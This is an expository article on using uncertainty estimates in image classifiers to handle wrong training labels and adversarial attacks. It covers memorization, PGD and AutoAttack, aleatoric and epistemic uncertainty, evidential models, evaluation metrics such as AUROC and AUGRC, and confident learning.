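# Using uncertainty estimates to make deep learning robust to wrong labels and adversarial attacks

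## Wrong labels, adversarial inputs and two kinds of uncertainty

A deep neural network that classifies images learns from examples that people or an automatic process have labelled in advance. Some of these labels are often wrong, and the network learns them along with the correct ones. Once the network is in use, an attacker can also change its answer by altering an input so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Researchers have mostly studied these problems separately, but the methods for both often rely on an estimate of how unsure the network is about an example. *Generalized Uncertainty of Deep Neural Networks* (Dong, 2023), a review of such estimates, deliberately defines uncertainty loosely, as any number or vector that one can compute from a network for a given example, with or without using the example's label. This definition covers the probability that a network attaches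 to its answer and, for example, how early in training the network got the example right.

### The classifier and its loss

Take a classifier with ten possible classes. For an input $x$, an array of pixel values, the network computes ten real numbers called logits, $z_1, \dots, z_{10}$. The softmax function turns these into probabilities,

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

which are all positive and sum to one. The class with the largest probability is the prediction.

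Training usually uses the cross-entropy loss, $L = -\log p_y$, to measure how badly these probabilities fit the label $y$. The loss is about 0.1 if the network gives the labelled class a probability of 0.9, 2.3 if it gives 0.1, and 6.9 if it gives 0.001. Gradient descent changes the network's weights, $\theta$, in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers the average loss on a batch of examples. An epoch is one pass through the whole training set.

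The derivative of the loss with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - y_k$, where $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. An example's effect on the weights is therefore proportional to the gap between the network's probabilities and the label, so an example that the network already fits has almost no effect.

### Three forms of label noise

Label noise means training labels that differ from the true class, and the noise rate $\tau$ is the fraction of labels that are wrong. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020) cites rates between 8.0% and 38.5% for real datasets. The survey describes noise with a transition matrix $T$, where $T_{ij}$ is the probability that an example of true class $i$ is labeled $j$.

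Under symmetric noise, every wrong label is equally likely. With $c$ classes and a noise rate of $\tau$, an example keeps its true label with probability $1-\tau$ and receives each of the others with probability $\tau/(c-1)$. With ten classes and a noise rate of 40%, a picture of a ship has a 60% chance of the label "ship" and a 4.4% chance of each other label. Class-dependent (or asymmetric) noise makes some mistakes more likely than others. For example, an annotator is more likely to mistake a dog for a cat than for a fish. Pair noise is the extreme form, in which every mislabelled example of a class receives the same wrong label. Under input-dependent noise, the chance of an error depends on the picture, so a dark, badly cropped photograph of a dog is more likely to be mislabelled than a clear one. Song and colleagues consider this the more realistic model, though researchers had studied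 it least because it is hard to formulate mathematically.

The form of label noise matters as much as its rate. With ten classes and symmetric noise, the true class remains the most common label for its examples until the rate reaches 90%. With pair noise, it stops being the most common at 50%, which is why a method that copes with 80% symmetric noise may fail at 45% pair noise. With input-dependent noise, the wrong labels are concentrated on images that a network would find hard anyway, so a high uncertainty score could mean either a wrong label or a hard image.

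Published noise rates can overstate the share of wrong labels. On a ten-class dataset, some experimenters replace a label with a class drawn at random from all ten, including the true one, so a "40%" noise rate makes only 36% of the labels wrong.

### Memorization and the order of learning

A network memorizes when it fits individual training labels, including wrong ones, that it cannot predict from a general pattern. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) gave the standard demonstration in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes, with a random one. A network of about 1.65 million weights reached 100% accuracy on these labels but scored 9.78% on test images, about what guessing achieves. With the true labels, the same network also reached 100% on the training images but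 scored 85.75% on the test images. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95.20% of the random labels, and still fitted around 90% with the usual methods for reducing overfitting. When only some of the CIFAR-10 labels were random, the networks still fitted all the labels, and test error rose steadily with the share of random ones.

Theorists are still trying to explain why networks with this much capacity predict well, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is one attempt. In a noisy dataset, this capacity means that a low loss on an example at the end of training is no evidence that its label is right.

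Networks behave differently earlier in training. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) trained a network for one epoch from 100 different random starting points and recorded how often it misclassified each of 1,000 examples. On real data, the network classified many examples correctly nearly every time and others incorrectly nearly every time. When they replaced the images with random noise, the examples differed about as much as chance alone would produce. So real images contain patterns that a network learns quickly and reliably. In a second experiment, they randomized between 20% and 80% of the labels. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as the network fitted the randomized labels.

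In *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels*, Liu, Razavian and colleagues (2020) randomly flipped 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels and tracked a network's predictions on the wrongly labelled images. Early in training, the network predicted the true class for many of these images. Later it switched to predicting the wrong labels.

Their explanation is based on the term $p_k - y_k$ in the gradient. At the start of training, the network fits nothing, and every example has about the same influence on the updates. Most labels are right, so the average update is in a useful direction. As the network learns the common patterns, the influence of correctly labelled examples shrinks towards zero, while that of wrongly labelled ones grows because the network is now confident in a class that the label contradicts. Eventually the wrong labels dominate the updates, and a model with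 enough degrees of freedom can fit each of them separately. Liu and colleagues proved that this happens even in a linear classifier that separates two clusters of points, with somewhat fewer dimensions than examples. The theorem does not extend to deep networks, but the same term enters their gradient in the same way.

How long the useful period lasts depends on the training recipe. *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) repeated the experiment with 20% symmetric noise, and the network had memorized almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50. In *Understanding the Interaction of Adversarial Training with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), accuracy on the wrong labels rose quickly only after epoch 60 and caught up with accuracy on the correct ones by epoch 100. Late learning also doesn't prove that a label is wrong. Arpit and colleagues found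 many real examples, with their original labels, that networks consistently got wrong after one epoch of training.

### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines an adversarial example as a valid input that lies within a distance $\varepsilon$ of a correctly classified input $x$ but that the classifier assigns to a different class. For images, the distance is usually the largest change to any single pixel value, written $\|\delta\|_\infty$ for a change $\delta$, and the customary limit on CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change all of them at once, each by at most eight levels up or down.

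The basic method for finding such a change is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_{x} L(f_\theta(x^t), y))\big).$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the network, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ is the projection that brings the result back inside the limit. Suppose that $\alpha$ is two levels, the limit is eight, and a pixel with an original value of 100 is at 107 after earlier steps. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value, with the weights held fixed. If the gradient at this pixel is positive, increasing its value raises the loss, so the step moves it to 109. That is nine levels from the original, so the projection pulls it back to 108. If the gradient were negative, the step would move the pixel to 105. The step uses only the sign of the gradient,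 so even a pixel with little influence on the loss moves by the full step. The attack usually begins at a random point within the limit.

Adversarial training turns this attack into a way of teaching. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote its aim as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(f_\theta(x+\delta), y) \Big].$$

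The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the allowed change that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by finding weights that keep the loss low even under that change. In practice, the trainer attacks each batch with a few PGD steps against the current network, then updates the weights on the attacked images as in ordinary training. With a ten-step attack, each update takes about nine times as much computation. Accuracy under attack also tends to start falling partway through training, which researchers call robust overfitting.

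The label $y$ appears in both halves of the objective. If it is wrong, the attack pushes the picture away from a class it never belonged to, and the update then trains the network to give the wrong answer throughout the neighbourhood. Memorizing wrong labels also seems to bring decision boundaries closer to ordinary pictures. When Arpit and colleagues trained networks on partly random labels, they counted the held-out images that had a point very close by which the network put in a different class. The count rose sharply as the network went from learning patterns to fitting noise.

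### Robust accuracy and AutoAttack

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under a stated attack, within a stated limit on how much the attack can change each input. The score depends on the attack. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% under a single gradient step of the full allowed size, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. The scores under attack are upper bounds on the network's accuracy against the strongest attack within the limit, since a stronger attack than those tested might lower them further.

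Many defences have looked robust because they were tested against weak attacks. Croce and Hein traced part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient nearly vanishes when a network puts almost all its probability on the right class. The computer then rounds the gradient to zero, so PGD has no direction in which to move. Multiplying all the logits by a large constant produces this effect without changing any predictions, so overconfidence alone can make a network appear robust. Dividing the logits by a constant made the attack work again on one published defence.

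Their remedy, AutoAttack, combines four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs and no gradients. An input counts towards robust accuracy only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on over 50 models from 35 papers and measured lower robust accuracy than originally reported in all but two cases. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They propose AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

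Researchers now commonly compare models by their accuracy under AutoAttack, which RobustBench, a public leaderboard, uses to rank them. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the leaderboard's 98 CIFAR-10 models at the 8/255 limit have a mean accuracy of 87.49% on unaltered images and 53.44% under AutoAttack. The most robust model reached 93.6% and 75.28%, respectively. The best model without any defence scores 99.5% on unaltered images.

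Part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people the attacked images that had fooled their best model under AutoAttack. From this small study, they estimated that about 10% of attacked images no longer fit their original label, and that people too would score only around 90%.

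### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

A network can be uncertain about an image because the image no longer looks like any one class, or because the network has not learned to recognise it. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) sets out the usual distinction. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from ambiguity or noise in the data, and more data does not remove it. For example, a handwritten digit may be so blurred that it could be a 4 or a 9. Training on a million more digits with the same blur would only teach the classifier that such digits are 4s about half the time, so it should give each class a probability of about one half.

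Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and it shrinks with more data. Suppose a classifier trained only on the ten CIFAR-10 classes is given a sharp photograph of an elephant, which is not one of those classes. Training on enough labelled elephants would remove the uncertainty. But softmax has to distribute all the probability over the ten classes, and nothing forces it to do so evenly, so the network may classify the elephant as a horse with 90% confidence. A low probability on the predicted class is therefore only a partial guide to epistemic uncertainty.

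The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is less firm than the definitions suggest. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that whether uncertainty is reducible depends on what one holds fixed. A second measurement of each example can separate classes that overlapped completely on the first, and a sharper scan would make the blurred digit readable. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) goes further and argues that the two-way split is too simple for machine learning, where researchers use the terms in conflicting ways. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that there is non-aleatoric uncertainty that no amount of further data from the same source can remove, but that a single observation of another kind can.

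Whether more labels reduce the uncertainty caused by label noise probably depends on how the errors arise. If a team of annotators always labels wolves as huskies, another 100,000 labels from the same team will not help, but one zoologist might quickly correct the error. If the annotators make random mistakes, extra labels from the same team would correct them. It therefore seems better to ask which action would resolve the uncertainty about an example than to ask which of the two kinds of uncertainty it is.

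Someone with an uncertainty estimate can act on it in four ways. They can drop the example from training or change its weight. Methods for noisy labels tend to discard examples that are hard to fit, whereas some forms of adversarial training give extra weight to examples near the decision boundary, assuming that their labels are right. They can change the label, either to another class or to a soft label, which spreads the probability over several classes. They can choose which extra data to include, which matters a good deal in adversarial training; Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best model on 300 million generated images. Finally, once the model is in use, they can withhold its answer and pass the input to a person. An attacker who knows about this rule will look for inputs on which the model is both wrong and confident, and standard AutoAttack does not search for those.

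## Choosing an uncertainty score and checking it

Dropping a training example, softening its label or refusing an input requires a score for how uncertain the network is about it. Dong sorts these scores by their source. Classic scores use the probabilities in a single prediction, and ensemble scores combine several predictions for the same input. Scores that Dong calls "deep" use how the network processes an example across its layers or over the course of training.

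### Scores from a single prediction

Three scores need only the softmax probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_K$ for the $K$ classes:

$$\text{maximum probability} = \max_k p_k, \qquad \text{entropy } H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k, \qquad \text{margin} = p_{(1)} - p_{(2)}.$$

Here $p_{(1)}$ and $p_{(2)}$ are the largest and second-largest probabilities, and the logarithm is natural. A low maximum probability, a high entropy and a small margin all indicate uncertainty. The network already computes these probabilities, so the scores need almost no extra computation.

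Maximum probability, entropy and margin can rank the same images differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives two classes a probability of 0.5 each on one image. On a second image, it gives one class 0.5 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine. The maximum probability is 0.5 for both. The second image is more uncertain by entropy (1.79 against 0.69), but the first is more uncertain by margin, the gap between the top two probabilities (0 against 0.44). Margin therefore seems better for finding images that sit between two classes, and entropy for images that don't clearly resemble any class.

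### Scores from several predictions

Dropout switches off a random part of a network's units at each training step, usually to reduce overfitting. Monte Carlo dropout leaves it on after training and runs the same input through the network $T$ times. If $p_k^t$ is the probability of class $k$ on pass $t$ and $\bar p_k$ is the average over all passes, the spread

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_k^t - \bar p_k)^2$$

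serves as the uncertainty score. Training costs nothing extra if the network already uses dropout, but each answer takes $T$ passes.

A deep ensemble consists of $M$ networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the average, $\bar p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p^m$. Training, storage and prediction each take $M$ times the resources of a single network. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) used 50 passes for dropout and ten networks for ensembles in its tests on smaller datasets. Ensembles are especially demanding with adversarial training, which already multiplies the computation needed to train each network several times. Some versions need less computation, such as a snapshot ensemble, which repeatedly lowers and raises the learning rate in a single training run and keeps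 a copy of the weights each time the network settles.

Several predictions also allow an estimate of the two kinds of uncertainty. The usual method splits the entropy of the average prediction:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\Big(H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^m)\Big)}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

If two members predict (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) on a two-class problem, their average is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of $\log 2 = 0.693$. Each member has an entropy of $-0.9\log 0.9 - 0.1\log 0.1 = 0.325$, so the average member entropy is also 0.325. The difference, 0.368, is the epistemic part, which comes from the members being fairly confident in different classes. If both members had predicted (0.5, 0.5), the total would still be 0.693, but all of it would be aleatoric.

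Total entropy cannot exceed $\log K$, so when every member is as unsure as possible, the epistemic part is zero, however little the members know. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Deep Learning* (He, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) traces epistemic uncertainty to the choice of model family, the fitting of the weights, and differences between the training data and later inputs. Networks that share an architecture and a training set differ mostly in how their weights were fitted, so they can all make the same mistake, such as taking an elephant for a horse, and the epistemic score is then low.

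### Evidential models

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, proposed a way to get a similar distinction from one network and one pass. In place of softmax probabilities, the last layer produces a non-negative number for each class, called the evidence $e_k$. Adding one gives the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over all the possible probability vectors:

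$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_k \alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}.$$

The sum $S$ measures the strength of the prediction, $\hat p_k$ is the expected probability of class $k$, and $u$ is the uncertainty score. With ten classes and no evidence, every concentration is 1, $S$ is 10 and $u$ is 1. With 40 units of evidence for one class and none for the others, $S$ is 50, $u$ falls to 0.2 and that class has an expected probability of 0.82. With nine units of evidence for every class, $S$ is 100 and $u$ is only 0.1, although every class still has an expected probability of 0.1. Softmax would give ten equal probabilities both for no evidence and for a lot of conflicting evidence.

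The evidential network's training loss combines the squared error of the expected probabilities, the variance of the Dirichlet distribution, and a penalty on evidence for any class other than the label. Sensoy and colleagues phased in the penalty over the first ten epochs. They illustrated the result by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. An ordinary network classified it as a 2, with high probability, between 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty score rose sharply once the rotation reached about 50 degrees.

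The score $u$ may not measure epistemic uncertainty. *Cross-entropy* is a proper loss, meaning that a forecaster minimises their expected loss by reporting their real belief. If a blurred digit is a 4 in 70% of cases, a prediction of 0.7 gives the lowest average loss. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (2022) showed that the losses proposed for evidential models lack this property for epistemic uncertainty. They reward a network for more or less confidence than it should have, and the uncertainty it learns does not shrink as the data grow. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023), in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, then asked whether any loss could do better.

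The difficulty follows from their definition of expected loss. Let $Q$ be a belief about the true class probabilities, $\hat Q$ the belief that the network reports, and $L(\hat Q, y)$ the loss when the label turns out to be $y$. The expected loss is

$$\sum_y \bar p_y \, L(\hat Q, y), \qquad \text{where } \bar p \text{ is the mean of } Q.$$

When a loss is computed from single outcomes, the expected loss of a report depends only on the mean of a person's belief. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair has the same mean, 50% heads, as someone who thinks it lands heads either 90% or 10% of the time and has no idea which. Both therefore expect the same loss from any given report, so the loss cannot give each of them a strict incentive to report their own belief.

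Bengs and colleagues proved that a loss cannot be proper under either of two sets of conditions. The first covers losses that only reward a higher expected probability for the observed class, which encourages overconfidence. The second covers losses that penalise concentrated beliefs strongly enough to encourage vagueness. The conditions generalise existing losses whose penalty is too weak or too strong, but they do not cover every possible loss. Bengs and colleagues conclude that learning epistemic uncertainty requires a Bayesian approach, which starts from a prior belief and updates it.

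Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what evidential networks learn instead. For several common losses, the ideal output is a Dirichlet distribution with concentrations $1 + \nu\,\eta_k(x)$, where $\eta_k(x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ and $\nu$ is a constant that depends on the weight of the penalty. The strength is then always $K + \nu$. With ten classes and $\nu = 90$, a perfectly trained network would have $u = 0.1$ on every image from the training distribution, whether it was trained on a thousand examples or a million.

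Evidential models can still be useful. *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) notes that many researchers consider them among the best methods for spotting unfamiliar inputs or choosing which examples to label. Shen and colleagues explain this by treating evidential models as detectors of unfamiliar inputs. They improved the results by training an evidential network to imitate the spread of many networks' predictions, but this requires much of the computation that evidential models were meant to avoid.

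### Scores from the course of training

Training-dynamics scores follow one example through training, and they use its label. The average margin is

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(z_y^{t} - \max_{k \neq y} z_k^{t}\Big),$$

where $z^t$ are the logits after epoch $t$ and $y$ is the given label. Unlike the margin of a single prediction, it is negative for as long as the network prefers some other class to the label. Forgetting counts how often the network goes from classifying the example correctly to classifying it incorrectly:

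$$\sum_{t=2}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat y^{\,t-1} = y \text{ and } \hat y^{\,t} \neq y\big],$$

where $\hat y^t$ is the prediction after epoch $t$. According to Dong, networks with different architectures tend to forget the same examples, and removing the examples that they rarely forget has little effect on accuracy. Another score of this kind is the share of epochs in which the network classifies the example correctly.

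These scores add little overhead to training. For 50,000 images and 100 epochs, computing the average margin requires storing at most five million numbers, or a single running sum per image. But the scores require a label and a training history, so they can't be computed for a new input after deployment.

Dong's category also covers scores computed from a finished network. One is prediction depth, the layer from which the prediction no longer changes. The prediction at each layer comes from comparing the example's features with those of training examples, so the training features must be stored and searched. Another score is the size of the smallest change to the input that alters the prediction. Finding it requires attacking every example. The number of PGD steps needed to alter the prediction is a substitute that takes less computation.

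### What a good score has to do

An uncertainty score can be good in three senses. The most demanding is that the predicted probabilities match the true distribution of classes for each input. A network that is certain a blurred digit is a 4 may be as accurate as possible, but its probabilities are wrong if half of such digits are 9s. Cross-entropy and squared error on held-out data measure this match because both are proper losses, but they measure it against the distribution of the held-out labels, so those labels need to be correct. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, for example, a network gets the lowest expected loss by giving a clear image of a ship a probability of only 0.6 of being a ship.

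*Calibration* only requires confidence to agree with accuracy on average. Among all predictions made with 80% confidence, 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{average confidence}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in bin $b$. If a bin has an average confidence of 95% and 80% of its predictions are right, it contributes its share of a gap of 15 points. Calibration does not guarantee usefulness. On two equally common classes, a network that ignores the image and always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated.

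*Ranking quality* depends only on whether wrong predictions have higher uncertainty than right ones. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for a random one. AUROC does not measure how many errors a classifier makes, so a poor classifier with easily recognised mistakes can have a higher AUROC than a good one.

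If a model can refuse inputs, both its coverage (the share of inputs it answers) and its selective risk (the error rate among those answers) matter. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, averages selective risk over all levels of coverage. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) found that AURC gives far too much weight to a few confident errors. Suppose a model makes ten predictions, one of them wrong. If the error has the fifth-highest confidence, the average selective risk is 0.085. If it has the highest, selective risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, 50% at the next and so on, and the average is 0.293.

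Their alternative, AUGRC, divides the accepted errors by the number of *all* inputs, including the refused ones. In the same example it rises only from 0.06 to 0.10. For ordinary classification errors it equals

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1 - \text{AUROC})\cdot a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

where $a$ is the accuracy on all inputs. A model with 90% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.90 scores 0.014, and one with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.85 scores 0.008. Lower is better, so the second model wins despite its worse ranking.

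Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and on five of them the top three changed when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. On CIFAR-10, a dropout-based score had a better AURC than another score with better accuracy and better ranking. The other score's four most confident errors, out of 446, accounted for much of the difference, and the images that produced such errors were ambiguous or mislabelled. A model can therefore get a worse AURC for being confidently right about a mislabelled test image.

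### Temperature scaling and the choice of a score

Trained networks are often overconfident. Temperature scaling corrects this after training by dividing all the logits by one number, the temperature $\mathcal{T}$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/\mathcal{T}}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\mathcal{T}}}.$$

One chooses $\mathcal{T}$ to minimise the cross-entropy on held-out examples. A value above 1 makes every prediction less confident. The largest logit stays the largest, so accuracy does not change.

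With two classes, temperature scaling cannot change how the maximum probability ranks examples, because that probability depends only on the gap between the two logits, and dividing every gap by the same number keeps their order. With more classes the ranking can change, although Dong writes that temperature scaling cannot improve it because it treats every example alike. Suppose there are ten classes, and one image has a single rival class two logits behind the winner and the others out of reach, while another has all nine rivals 4.3 logits behind. The maximum probabilities are 0.88 and 0.89 at a temperature of 1, but 0.73 and 0.49 at a temperature of 2, so the order reverses. In practice the effect seems to be small. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024), in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, tested 19 methods and found that temperature scaling greatly reduced calibration error on ImageNet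 but did no better than the unmodified network on AUROC.

The held-out examples need correct labels here too. If a fifth of the labels are wrong, a network that always predicts the true class matches only 80% of them, and the fitted temperature would lower its confidence to about that level.

Which of these properties matters depends on the use. A score used to filter training examples, or to pass the most uncertain inputs to a person, needs to rank them well but can be badly calibrated. The ranking must also suit the task. A filter for wrong labels should rank mislabelled examples above correctly labelled ones, and a high AUROC for detecting prediction errors does not show that it does. Calibration matters if someone interprets the score as a probability or sets a fixed threshold such as "refuse below 90%". Probabilities used as soft labels should match the true distribution, because the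 next network will learn any errors in them.

For plain error detection, scores that take more computation help little. On ImageNet, Mucsányi and colleagues found that most methods came within 0.014 AUROC of a maximum-probability baseline from a single network trained with cross-entropy. Evidential models did considerably better, but they were less accurate, and their advantage disappeared at similar accuracy. Predicting how much human annotators disagree about an image is harder, and in the same study nearly all methods' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.37 to 0.46 with that disagreement. Results on small datasets are also a weak guide to results on larger ones. For nine of the study's 13 tasks, the ranking of methods on CIFAR-10 differed substantially from the ranking on ImageNet.

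### Whether the two uncertainties come apart

The entropy split would be useful for noisy data if its aleatoric part responded to bad labels and its epistemic part to missing data. *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2022) found that the two estimates affect each other and that ensembles separate them best. Mucsányi and colleagues were more pessimistic. The two estimates had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 on ImageNet in all 12 methods to which they could apply the split, and at least 0.93 on CIFAR-10 in 11 of them, so images that scored high on one usually scored high on the other.

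De Jong and colleagues object that this correlation does not prove failure, because if blurred images are also rare in the training data, correct estimates of the two uncertainties would rise together. Mucsányi and colleagues had anticipated this objection and estimated that the unavoidable correlation on ImageNet is no more than 0.45, though their figure relies on a model's epistemic estimate. They also found a pair of scores with a correlation of 0.15 by combining an ordinary network with a separate measure of how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes.

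De Jong and colleagues' own test changes one kind of uncertainty at a time. They trained networks on between 1% and 100% of a dataset, which should change only the epistemic estimate. They then trained on the full dataset with 0% to 100% of the labels randomly swapped, which should change only the aleatoric estimate. To pass, each estimate must rise when its own kind of uncertainty increases and stay constant when only the other does. Without the second requirement, total uncertainty would pass as an estimate of either kind.

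The entropy split did fairly well on CIFAR-10 with added label noise. Its aleatoric estimate rose with the noise, and its epistemic estimate stayed roughly level until all the labels were random, when it fell. With a rival method, in which the network predicts a variance for each logit, both estimates rose.

The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty did worse when the amount of data changed. The aleatoric estimate should have stayed constant but rose as the dataset grew. Memorization is probably the reason, because de Jong and colleagues trained for more epochs on smaller datasets, and a network trained on the same 500 images thousands of times will be too confident about everything. An ensemble showed a similar pattern on ImageNet, where label noise barely affected the epistemic estimate (correlation 0.015), but the aleatoric estimate had a correlation of 0.947 with the loss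 of accuracy from having less data. When they fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained networks on CIFAR-10, the separation failed in both directions, with unwanted correlations above 0.9.

In networks trained from scratch, average member entropy is a reasonable sign that a dataset has become noisier, but it does not identify the noisy examples. De Jong and colleagues measured averages over whole datasets, and they point out that good separation between datasets does not guarantee good separation between individual images.

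### After the wrong labels have been memorized

These scores become less reliable on the training set once the network has memorized it. Suppose a picture of a ship is labelled "truck" and the network fits that label with a probability of 0.999. The maximum probability and the margin are then close to 1 and the entropy is close to 0, just as for a correctly labelled truck. The scores indicate high confidence because they measure agreement with a label the network has already memorized.

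An ensemble doesn't help detect a wrong label if every member has memorized it. If the wrong label is "truck", all the members confidently predict "truck", so their average entropy and their disagreement both fall to nearly zero. Monte Carlo dropout may give slightly more varied predictions, since randomly dropping units can change a memorized answer, but training with dropout also pushes those predictions towards the wrong label. An ensemble is more informative if some members have never trained on the example, because they can't have memorized its label.

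Evidential training may make matters worse. Its loss rewards evidence for the given label and penalizes evidence for every other class. For the ship mislabelled as a truck, it therefore penalizes evidence for "ship". As evidence for "truck" accumulates, $S$ grows and the uncertainty $u$ shrinks.

Training-dynamics scores are more reliable because they include measurements from before the network memorizes wrong labels, but averaging over more epochs dilutes those measurements. Suppose that the mislabelled ship has a margin of −4 for 60 epochs and +6 afterwards, while a correctly labelled image has +6 throughout. After 100 epochs the average margins are 0 and 6. After 300 they are 4 and 6, and the average for a difficult image with a correct label could easily fall in between. Forgetting counts can also miss wrong labels. If the network's prediction disagrees with an example's label until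 the network memorizes it, and agrees from then on, the count is zero, the same as for the easiest images in the dataset. One therefore has to record separately when the network first learned each example.

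## Finding the wrong labels in a dataset

A trained network may have memorized wrong labels, so an audit usually starts with predictions from networks that never trained on the example being checked. The auditor gets these by cross-validation. They split the data into, say, four parts, train a network on three of them, and record its probabilities for the fourth, then repeat this until every part has been held out once. The auditor then scores how badly each label fits its prediction, flags the worst cases, asks people to check them, and corrects or removes the labels that turn out to be wrong.

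Flagging every label that the network disagrees with produces too many false alarms. A network with 80% accuracy disagrees with 20% of the labels even if all of them are right. Guo (2026) measured this in *Hard or Mislabeled?* on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which people have since relabelled. ResNet-50, a standard network, disagreed with the original label on a quarter of the images, and only 28% of those labels were wrong.

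### Confident learning

Networks are also more confident about some classes than others, so a fixed cutoff would treat the classes unequally. In *Confident Learning* (2019), Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang gave each class its own threshold, the average probability of the class among the examples that carry its label:

$$t_j = \frac{1}{|X_j|}\sum_{x \in X_j} \hat p_j(x),$$

where $X_j$ is the set of examples labelled $j$ and $\hat p_j(x)$ is the out-of-sample probability of class $j$. The method counts an example as truly belonging to class $j$ if $\hat p_j(x) \ge t_j$. If several classes reach their thresholds, the one with the highest probability wins. If none does, the method leaves the example out of the count.

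Suppose the thresholds are 0.8 for cat and 0.6 for dog, and an image labelled "dog" has probabilities of 0.85 for cat and 0.15 for dog. Only the cat probability reaches its threshold, so the image counts as a cat labelled "dog", and the auditor flags it. If the probabilities were 0.7 and 0.3, the network would still predict a cat, but neither would reach its threshold, so the auditor would not flag the image.

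Now take 100 images, 60 labelled "cat" and 40 labelled "dog". The count matrix might look like this:

| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat (60) | 45 | 5 | 10 |
| Dog (40) | 8 | 24 | 8 |

The uncounted images still have labels that may be wrong, so the next step scales each row up to the number of images with that label. The first row becomes 54 and 6, the second 10 and 30. Dividing by 100 gives the estimated joint distribution of given and true labels, with 16% of the labels wrong. In general, with $C_{ij}$ for the counts, $n_i$ for the number of examples labelled $i$ and $n$ for the total,

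$$\hat Q_{ij} = \frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{C_{ij}}{\sum_k C_{ik}}.$$

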